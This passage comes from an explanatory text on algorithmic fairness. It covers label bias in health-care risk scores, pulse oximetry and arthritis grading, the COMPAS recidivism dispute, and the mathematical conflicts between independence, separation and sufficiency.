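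The cost model would still pass a calibration check, since patients with a predicted cost of $7,000 cost $7,000 in both groups. But at that cost, patients from group A have a need level of 7, while those from group B have a need level of 10. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional validity checks would have approved cost as a label, because hospitals measure it reliably. Adding a fairness rule to the model usually does not help, because most such rules rely on the same label. Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) illustrate this.

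### The care management study

The best-known case of label bias comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programs give people with complex health problems extra support, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

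Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works. In this study, the researchers had its inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict and the patients' later health. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white.

The algorithm used each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs from the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who decided whether the program would help.

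The researchers then compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in the risk of death.

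The scores were close to calibrated for cost, so an auditor who checked the algorithm only against cost, the outcome it was trained to predict, would have cleared it. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients, or $1,144 less when the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses. A simple comparison of averages would have hidden this, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540) but also had more active conditions (1.9 against 1.2).

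The kinds of care also differed. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This pattern looks more like late treatment than economical care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad causes. Poverty makes it harder to use health care, even with insurance, because of transport, work and childcare, and race can affect how patients and doctors interact. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Some of the extra spending on white patients may also have bought care of little value. In that case, cost would still be a poor measure of need, but partly because white patients were overtreated.

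To estimate how much the bias mattered, the researchers simulated a version of the program without it. They took the white patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures describe the racial makeup of the group that the algorithm selects, not the share of Black patients who get help.

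A hospital also should not expect 46.5% from a better model. The simulation used patients' illnesses as they turned out, which are not available when a model makes its predictions. It also only ever replaced white patients with Black ones, leaving sick white patients below the cut-off where they were. A second experiment gives a more practical estimate. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, all of which excluded race and differed only in the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in data held back from training.

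| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. A developer who compared the models only on how well they found expensive patients would have chosen the one trained on cost.

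Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled in the program, 19.2% were Black. In a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure was 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level raised it to 26.9%. The simulation leaves out factors that affect real enrollment, such as administrative rules. Even so, it gives little reason to expect that doctors who review a biased score will catch the bias.

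### What changed afterward

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the label to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

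This is strong evidence that developers can fix this kind of label bias without new fairness techniques. But the evidence comes from a trial of a new label, which the manufacturer planned to build into a later version, so it does not show what hospitals use today. In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer still warned that developers who are careless about what they take from past data will "teach algorithms bad lessons".

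Obermeyer returned to the subject in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), a podcast episode from the health policy research organization KFF about how far the industry has come since the study. There are reasons to doubt that it has come far enough. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) writes that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors, which hospitals need in order to examine the labels that vendors' algorithms are trained to predict.

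### Diagnoses depend on who gets tested

Chronic conditions are a better label than cost, but a condition enters the record only after somebody diagnoses it. A person with undiagnosed diabetes therefore looks the same in the data as a person without diabetes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) traces underdiagnosis in medical data to substandard care and to barriers that keep vulnerable people away from doctors.

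Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 20% of each group has diabetes. Doctors test 80% of the first group and 50% of the second, without regard to who is ill. The records will show 160 cases in the first group and 100 in the second. As with unequal policing, a model trained on these records will look accurate when an auditor tests it against those same records.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes this kind of problem as *Y* = *ZY\**, where *Y\** is the true outcome and *Z* is 1 if someone observed it and 0 otherwise. A recorded zero can therefore mean "tested and healthy" or "never tested". In the example, 200 people in the first group went untested, so the records show only that between 16% and 36% of that group has diabetes. For the second group, the range is 10% to 60%. Without further assumptions, we cannot tell from these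 data which group has the higher rate of diabetes.

If we also assume that untested people resemble tested ones, we get the right answer here, because 160 out of 800 and 100 out of 500 are both 20%. In practice, though, doctors tend to test people they already suspect of being ill, and their suspicions may be more accurate for some groups than for others. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) adds that even a recorded diagnosis can reflect a clinician's judgment, social context or limited resources rather than standard diagnostic criteria.

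Access to care also affects which features predict the outcome. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they mark people who use a lot of health care and are probably also more likely to have a stroke diagnosed and recorded. The model may therefore give a low score to someone who rarely sees a doctor, even if their real risk is high.

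Missed care can also raise a risk score. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* (2026) warns that models may learn to treat missed visits, late booking and fewer laboratory tests as signs of biological risk, when they are often signs of poverty. A woman who could not get to the clinic may then hear that her pregnancy is dangerous. The mistake might bring her useful help, but it might also frighten her and direct attention to her body when she needs bus fare. So an auditor cannot assume that poor access makes a group look healthier than it is.

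### Instruments and expert grades

Measurements from a device can be biased, as diagnoses can, even though no doctor's opinion comes into them. A pulse oximeter, for example, clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying from how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device tends to overstate the oxygen level of people with dark skin.

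In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels in blood drawn from an artery at nearly the same time. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which usually reassures a doctor, the blood sample showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. The study used race as a stand-in for skin color, which hospitals rarely record, so it probably measures the relationship between skin color and error imprecisely.

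Suppose a developer trains a model to warn of low oxygen and uses the oximeter reading as the label. If a patient's reading is a falsely high 94%, the model learns that "no warning" is the right answer, and a test against other oximeter readings will count that answer as correct. An arterial blood test would reveal the error, but it is painful and doctors order it mostly for patients they are already worried about, so a patient with a falsely reassuring reading is less likely to get one.

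In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on more people, with a wider range of skin tones. Better devices would help future patients but would not correct the readings already in hospital databases, which developers will keep using to train models for years.

A standard can also be flawed when experts apply it by hand. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, developed in the 1950s on white British patients. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage in the knee that the scale does not measure.

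Emma Pierson and colleagues, including Obermeyer, tested the second explanation in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). They trained a model on knee X-rays to predict patients' own reports of pain instead of radiologists' grades. Black patients reported more pain on average, and the standard grades accounted for 9% of this racial gap, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. The researchers found similar results for patients with lower incomes and less education. The improvement depended on a diverse training set.

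The model's only input was the X-ray, so stress is a poor explanation for its results. But Gichoya and colleagues later showed that models can identify a patient's race from X-rays. A model could therefore narrow the unexplained gap by predicting more pain for all Black patients, without detecting any damage. The 43% figure alone does not rule this out. A stronger test is whether the model can predict which of a patient's two knees hurts more, since the patient's race is the same for both.

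Doctors consider the severity of arthritis when they decide who should have a knee replacement, so a poor measure of severity can affect who gets surgery. If the scale misses real damage, a model trained to copy the radiologists will miss it too, and its developers will still report high accuracy. More than half of the gap remained unexplained in the study, so causes outside the knee may also contribute.

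### Checking one measure against another

In all these studies, the researchers exposed the problem by taking people from different groups who had the same value on one measure and comparing them on a second measure of the same thing. Obermeyer and colleagues checked cost against illness, Sjoding and colleagues checked oximeter readings against arterial blood tests, and Pierson and colleagues checked radiologists' grades against reported pain. If the groups differ on the second measure, at least one of the two measures works differently for them.

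Obermeyer and colleagues used the condition E[*Y* | *R*, white] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black], which requires white and Black people with the same score *R* to have the same average *Y*. This is a form of calibration. The algorithm roughly met the condition when *Y* was cost but failed it when *Y* was the number of chronic conditions.

The check works only if the second measure depends less on access than the first. In the cost model, patients with a score of $7,000 are at need level 7 if they come from group A and level 10 if they come from group B. An auditor who cannot see need might count diagnosed illnesses instead. In this example, patients have one illness for each level of need, but doctors diagnose every illness in group A and only some of those in group B.

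| Share of illnesses diagnosed in group B | Diagnosed illnesses, group A | Diagnosed illnesses, group B | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 10 | Group B is 43% sicker at the same score |
| 85% | 7 | 8.5 | Group B is 21% sicker |
| 70% | 7 | 7 | No bias |
| 60% | 7 | 6 | The score favors group B |

The model is equally biased in every row. When underdiagnosis is as severe as underspending, the two errors cancel out and the auditor finds no bias, and when underdiagnosis is more severe, the auditor finds bias in the wrong direction.

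The same concern applies to the study of the care management score, which counted chronic conditions from diagnoses and had laboratory values only for patients whose doctors had ordered the tests. If doctors underdiagnosed Black patients, the true difference in illness was larger than 26.3%. The finding of bias would still hold, but if the study had found no bias, underdiagnosis could have been the reason.

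The best second measures come from examining people whether or not they seek care. For example, the US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey tests blood from a sample of the general population, so it finds diabetes in people who have never been diagnosed. Such surveys are expensive, some people decline to take part, and the results can rarely be linked to one hospital's scores. An auditor can still use them to estimate how many cases are missing from the records in each group.

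*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, one of two newer methods that are meant to catch the problem before a hospital starts using a model. AEquity measures how readily a model can learn a given label for each group. In a test on the care management problem, which used only 1,024 patients (3% of the data), it found a difference between Black and white high-risk patients when the label was cost, but none when the label was active chronic conditions. It can therefore compare candidate labels with little data. But it doesn't measure need itself, so it could approve a label that underdiagnosis has distorted.

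*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) tests whether a model is predicting something it should not. One motivating case is a British welfare algorithm meant to find fraud. Its label recorded whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so it covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. Investigators later found that the algorithm made more errors for some age and disability groups.

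Coston's test requires one forbidden outcome, such as race, and one or more acceptable outcomes that stand in for the true target, such as grades and later employment in college admissions. The auditor recalibrates the model's scores for each outcome, so that differences in base rates do not distort the comparison, and then measures the average error. The model passes only if it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the forbidden one. In an admissions example, the test established that the model met this standard when the forbidden outcome was gender, but not when it was race.

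A model that fails the test may not be predicting race, since the test is designed to avoid passing bad models and may fail some good ones. A model can also pass, by predicting grades better than it predicts race, and still underrate a group whose grades understate its ability. A hospital could adapt the test by making high spending the forbidden outcome and measures of illness the acceptable ones, but it would again need measures of illness that it trusts.

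When no better label is available, it may help to give the model less information. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines this option, including for the care management problem. Suppose the two equally ill patients from the start cost $1,000 and $700 only because they live at different distances from the hospital. A model that includes distance will score them at $1,000 and $700. If near and distant patients are equally common, a model without distance will score both at $850. This predicts each patient's cost less accurately but ranks the two better by need, because they are equally ill.

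The paper's general rule is to leave out a feature if, given the other features, it is correlated in opposite directions with the label and with the true target. The rule excludes distance if people who live far away have lower costs but are slightly sicker. But applying it requires some knowledge of the true target, which the developer lacks. Even without distance, other features, such as a low number of past visits, may indicate who lives far away.

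### When cost is the right target

When an insurer sets aside money for next year's bills, cost is both the label and the true target, so a model that predicts $700 for the second patient is correct. Replacing cost with a measure of illness would give the insurer an inaccurate budget and would not help the patient.

Defenders of the care management algorithm can make a version of this argument, since the program exists partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that cost was a reasonable choice and standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

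To save money, a care management program must find patients whose costs it can reduce, and these are not always the most expensive patients. A patient who needs a $100,000 operation next year will need it whether or not a nurse calls every week. Care management programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and home help. A hospital that cares only about its finances should therefore train the algorithm to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. In the retraining experiment, this change raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

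The same reasoning complicates the case for predicting illness. The hospital needs to know who would benefit most from the program, and the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones the program can help. Health systems assume that need and benefit go together because they seldom have the data to estimate benefit directly. A randomized trial could provide that data by offering places to eligible patients by lottery and then seeing whose health improved.

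Cost forecasts are not neutral when they determine who gets the money. Stanford HAI's *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Health Plan Payments* (2022) describes the formulas that US insurance marketplaces use to estimate what each member will cost, so that insurers with sicker members do not suffer ruinous losses. Current formulas underpredict spending for some groups, which means insurers lose money on those members and have a reason to avoid them.

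Even a perfectly accurate spending forecast can preserve an old shortage. Suppose a health system pays clinics according to predicted spending, and one clinic serves people like the first patient while another serves people like the second. The clinics receive $1,000 and $700 per patient for the same amount of illness. The second clinic can then afford only $700 of care per patient, so its patients cost $700 again and the next year's forecast is also accurate. To break the cycle, the health system has to pay the second clinic more than its patients have cost in the past, which will never happen if payments follow an accurate forecast.

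## The main statistical fairness tests and why they conflict

An auditor who trusts the label can still compare two groups in several ways. The auditor can check whether the system flags both equally often, makes mistakes about both equally often, or gives scores that mean the same thing for both. Barocas and colleagues reduce the many formal definitions of fairness to these three, called *independence*, *separation* and *sufficiency*. They warn that none is enough to prove a system fair, because a blatantly unfair system can satisfy any one of them.

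The problem is older than machine learning. As Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*, by the 1970s specialists in school and job testing had proposed several competing definitions of fairness and shown that no test could meet all of them.

### The definitions

Let S be a person's score, *t* the threshold, Y the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not) and G the person's group, *a* or *b*.

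Independence requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

P(S > *t* | G = *a*) = P(S > *t* | G = *b*).

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires a system to select the same proportion of people from each group. It addresses access to jobs, university places and other goods that a group may have been shut out of. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify when a court predicts crime. Because the definition ignores true outcomes, such as whether someone has a disease, a hiring lottery satisfies it, and a perfectly accurate blood test can fail it when the disease is more common in one group.

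Separation requires equal error rates. Among people with the same outcome, the system must flag the same share of each group:

P(S > *t* | Y = *y*, G = *a*) = P(S > *t* | Y = *y*, G = *b*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

With *y* = 0 this compares false positive rates, and with *y* = 1 it compares sensitivity. The principle is that people who behave the same way should run the same risk of a mistake. Suppose defendants who would come to court get higher scores in one group than in the other. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that the defendants with higher scores have done nothing to warrant them.

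Sufficiency requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = *s*, G = *a*) = P(Y = 1 | S = *s*, G = *b*).

*Calibration within groups* also requires this shared rate to equal *s*. This test concerns what a score means to the person using it. If a score of 30% meant a 40% risk for one group and a 20% risk for the other, a judge would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently because of their group.

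Risk scores can be calibrated even if they ignore relevant differences between people. Suppose a court gives defendants from one district calibrated individual scores for their risk of missing a court date, but gives everyone from another district that district's base rate of 20%. The scores for the second district are also calibrated, even though a woman there who has never missed a court date gets the same score as a man who has missed all of his.

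Auditors often check a simpler version of sufficiency called *predictive parity*, which requires the positive predictive value (PPV) to be the same in both groups. A calibrated score can fail this check. Suppose a system flags everyone who scores above 50%, and everyone it flags scores either 60% or 90%. If the flagged people in one group are split evenly between the two scores, that group's PPV is 75%. If four-fifths of the flagged people in the other group score 60%, that group's PPV is 66%.

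These definitions all compare groups. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed comparing individuals instead, on the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. Someone first has to define a distance *d*(*i*, *j*) that measures how different persons *i* and *j* are for the task at hand. For a yes-or-no decision, the system is then fair if

|P(flag *i*) − P(flag *j*)| ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*).

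Under individual fairness, if two defendants are 0.1 apart on a measure of similarity, their chances of being flagged may differ by at most ten percentage points. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule for people just above and just below it, because the chance jumps from 0% to 100%, so a system may have to decide close cases at random. The rule addresses arbitrary treatment of individuals, which equal group averages can hide, as with the résumé system that penalized Black applicants for one type of job and favored them for another. Kleinberg and colleagues describe individual fairness as a stronger notion than their group conditions. But someone has to supply the measure of similarity, and it can bring back the old problems. For example, if it includes past arrests, two people who behaved identically but were policed unequally will count as different.

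### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these definitions became a public controversy in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to later criminal records. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters counted a new offense within two years as reoffending if it led to a jail booking. They excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing court, and treated both medium and high scores as a flag. The counts below come from their analysis, and the percentages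 are calculated from those counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Sensitivity | 72.0% | 52.3% |
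| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it had failed to flag 48% of the white defendants and 28% of the Black ones. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

Differences in age and criminal record explain part of this gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The odds were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and seriousness of the charge.

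Northpointe replied that ProPublica had made the wrong comparison. The company's analysis showed that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that the Black and white defendants it flagged were about equally likely to reoffend. Three other critics, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, argued that the proper test was calibration and reported that COMPAS passed it.

Chouldechova then ran all of these tests on ProPublica's data. COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race, and it satisfied predictive parity when people were flagged for scores above a cutoff of 4 or higher. But the error rates differed by race across the range of cutoffs. Some critics had said that ProPublica should have counted only scores above 7 as a flag, but a large gap remained there too. A cutoff that high also fits poorly with estimates, cited by Chouldechova, that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times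 as costly as a false alarm. Under the threshold formula given earlier, a ratio of 2.6 would justify flagging anyone with a risk above 28%, and a ratio of 15 would lower that threshold to about 6%.

ProPublica replied that Northpointe's figures reflected the interests of its customers, mainly judges, and that the results look very different to defendants, particularly those the program wrongly flags. Chouldechova's analysis shows that if a flag adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence, the average racial difference in added time among people who will not reoffend is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, a flag that added 12 months would lengthen the sentences of Black defendants who do not reoffend by about 2.6 months more, on average, than those of white defendants who do not reoffend.

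Both sides had their main facts right, though the evidence that scores meant the same thing for Black and white defendants is weaker than the evidence that error rates differed. Among defendants whom COMPAS did not flag, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again, so a low score did not indicate the same risk for both groups. High scores also indicated different risks for women and men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

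*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica's dataset also contained too large a share of reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% after correction. The error changes the positive predictive values, which depend on the mix of reoffenders and non-reoffenders. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each rate covers only one of those categories, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

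### Why the tests conflict

Northpointe could not have satisfied everyone by improving the program's design. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for a slightly weaker form of separation, which requires only that both groups have the same average score among people with the outcome, and likewise among people without it.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its members without the outcome and *y* the average score of those with it. Because calibrated scores match the actual rates at every level, the average score of the whole group must equal *p*. The average is also a weighted mix of *x* and *y*. Therefore

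(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

Moving *py* to the other side gives (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). If *y* is less than 1, this means that

*x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same for both. The right side must then be the same too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is when *y* = 1. Then *x* = 0, and the system predicts perfectly, giving 100% to everyone with the outcome and 0% to everyone else.

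For example, suppose that 20% of defendants in one group and 40% in another miss court, and that those who miss it have an average risk score of 60% in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, the defendants who come to court must average 10% in the first group and about 27% in the second. A developer could equalize these two averages while keeping the scores calibrated, but the averages for defendants who miss court would then differ.

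Independence conflicts with each of the other two definitions as well. It conflicts with calibration because the average score in each group has to equal that group's base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same scores. To see the conflict with separation, write the share of a group that the system flags as

*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

With a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 12.5% in both groups, the system flags 25% of the first group and 37.5% of the second. These shares can match only if sensitivity equals the false positive rate, in which case the system flags people who miss court and people who appear at the same rate. Matsui Smola and Smola prove more generally that when base rates differ, no useful score can satisfy any two of independence, separation and sufficiency, except that a perfect score satisfies both separation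 and sufficiency.

This also limits the popular remedy of transforming the features so that they no longer reveal a person's group. If the new features satisfy both independence and separation, every model built on them does too. But when base rates differ between groups, such features carry no information about the outcome either.

Running more tests does not solve the problem. Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that when data can take infinitely many values, no finite list of tests like these can establish that two groups' data are the same. Many of the differences the tests miss have no bearing on the decision, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. In the COMPAS data, the difference left after the two most informative comparisons was too small to measure.

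### What equal predictive value does to error rates

Chouldechova found a formula that shows how large the conflict is for a system that only flags people or leaves them alone:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity,

where FPR is the false positive rate. It follows from counting. Among *N* people, the system correctly flags *N* × *p* × sensitivity. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

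The pretrial program described earlier had a base rate of 20%, a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 75%. The formula gives a false positive rate of (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.75 = 12.5%, which matches the original table. For a second group with a base rate of 40% and the same PPV and sensitivity, the rate is (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.75 = 33.3%. People in the second group who come to court are therefore more than two and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged, although the program catches the same share of those who miss court and its flags are equally reliable in both groups.

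Full sufficiency widens the gap further. For a yes-or-no decision, it requires the two groups to have the same risk among unflagged people as well as among flagged people. The last column of this table adds the requirement for unflagged people.

| Per 1,000 people | First group | Second group, same PPV and sensitivity | Second group, full sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss court | 200 | 400 | 400 |
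| Flagged | 250 | 500 | 625 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Risk among people not flagged | 6.7% | 20% | 6.7% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% | 93.8% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 33.3% | 41.7% |

Once the two risks are fixed, the base rate determines how many people the system has to flag. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives a method for using calibrated scores to find the best decisions that meet this requirement. The method generally uses a different rule for each group and decides some cases at random. It can also find the decisions that come closest to equal error rates while keeping full sufficiency, and these often perform nearly as well as the best ones. But two people with the same score may get different decisions because of their group or a random draw, which would be hard to explain to a person jailed as a result.

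Chouldechova's formula also helps explain the COMPAS results. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Black defendants' higher base rate of rearrest alone would make it 1.63 times as high. COMPAS's higher sensitivity for Black defendants multiplies that ratio by another 1.38, while its slightly higher PPV for them reduces it by 15%. Given how COMPAS worked at that cutoff, different base rates account for much of the gap but not all of it.

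If the two groups' base rates stay as they are, a developer has to let something else differ. Chouldechova considers three options:

- Keep PPV and false positive rates equal, and let sensitivity differ. To match the white false positive rate, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 48% of white ones.
- Keep PPV and sensitivity equal, and let false positive rates differ.
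- Keep both error rates equal, and let PPV differ. With the white error rates applied to everyone, a flag would be right about 70% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white ones.

Chouldechova suggests that the third option may be best in some cases, because the first two reduce the disparity for one set of defendants but may increase it for another. A court could try the third option by using different cutoffs for Black and white defendants.

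### What the theorem assumes

These proofs also apply to human decision-makers, as Kleinberg and colleagues state of their own result. A judge who decides whom to detain also sorts people into two categories, and an auditor with the same records could calculate the judge's PPV, sensitivity and false positive rate. A court that abandoned COMPAS would therefore still face the conflict, although its judges might predict better or worse than the program.

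The proofs take the labels as given. COMPAS is supposed to predict new offenses, but ProPublica and Chouldechova could observe only arrests and charges. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. If the police catch one group more readily, part of the difference in recorded base rates comes from policing. For illustration, if Black and white defendants reoffended equally often but the police caught white reoffenders 77% as often as Black ones, that would produce the whole difference between the recorded rates of 51.4% and 39.4%. The base rates for true outcomes would then be equal, and the fairness definitions would no longer have to conflict.

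The theorem also treats base rates as fixed, but an institution can sometimes change them. In the earlier example of two districts, rides to court lowered everyone's rate of missed dates to 10%. That would prevent many missed dates and remove the conflict between the fairness tests.

### How much small tolerances help

Few auditors would insist that two error rates match exactly, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a similar limit applies to approximate fairness. A score can nearly satisfy their three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. A court cannot tell from this theorem whether a gap of five percentage points is large enough to matter.

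Matsui Smola and Smola give a more usable limit for independence and separation. For a yes-or-no decision, it is

|sensitivity − FPR| ≤ (*ε* + *ρ*) / |*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ|.

Here *ε* is the gap between the shares of the two groups that the system flags, *ρ* is the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate, and *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the base rates. The left side measures how well the system distinguishes people with the outcome from those without it. If the base rates are 20% and 40% and each gap may be at most five points, the left side can be at most 50 points. For the pretrial program it is 75% − 12.5% = 62.5 points, so the program would have to become less informative to stay within these limits.

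A weak predictor like COMPAS could have equal error rates across races and still flag them at similar rates. Its sensitivity exceeds its false positive rate by only 27 to 29 points, depending on race. An equally informative system with the same error rates for both races would flag them at rates only three to four points apart, compared with 24 for COMPAS, but it would no longer have equal predictive value.

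Equal error rates and equal PPV, the two criteria in the COMPAS dispute, are harder to combine. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that developers can often achieve both to within a small margin. In one analysis, they counted the combinations of error rates and PPV, in whole percentage points, that two groups could have. The total rose from 3,640 with exact equality to 199,314 with a margin of ten points. These combinations are mathematically possible, but a trained model may not be able to produce them.

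Bell and colleagues then used real data on exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other outcomes. For 32 combinations of an outcome and a trait such as sex or race, they searched for a set of people to select that would nearly equalize both error rates and PPV. In 29 of the 32, they found such a set for at least one number of people selected. Base rates near 50% made the task easier, so the size of the gap between groups was not the only factor. One outcome related to travel time had base rates from 48.5% to 69.2% across racial groups, and suitable sets existed when the program selected between 5% and 55% of people. For a Ukrainian exam in German, with base rates of 27% for rural and 8.6% for urban students, they found no suitable set for any number of people selected.

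This is encouraging, but the search chose the sets using everyone's actual outcome, and a court has to decide before it knows who will reoffend. The results therefore show that fair selections exist in the data, but not that a model could find them. Bell and colleagues leave open how a model would do this.

Chouldechova's formula can be used to check what a tolerance can achieve. Suppose the first group has the same results as before, and the second is allowed a PPV five points higher and a sensitivity five points lower. If the second group's base rate is 30%, its false positive rate can fall to 16.2%, within five points of the first group's 12.5%. If its base rate is 40%, the rate can fall only to 25.1%, twice that of the first group. This fits the guidance of Bell and colleagues, who found solutions with a five-point margin when base rates differed by up to ten points, and in some cases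 up to 20.

The base rates for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data differ by 12 points, which is just small enough for the two groups' positive predictive values, sensitivities and false positive rates to each be within five points. If the results for white defendants stayed the same, Black defendants could have a positive predictive value of 64.1%, a sensitivity of 47.3% and a false positive rate of 28.0%. To reach these figures, a court would probably need a higher cutoff for Black defendants, so two people with the same score could receive different decisions because of their race. Among the Black defendants in ProPublica's data, about 300 fewer people would be wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend, and about 470 more reoffenders would be missed.

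## Whether unequal error rates prove unfairness

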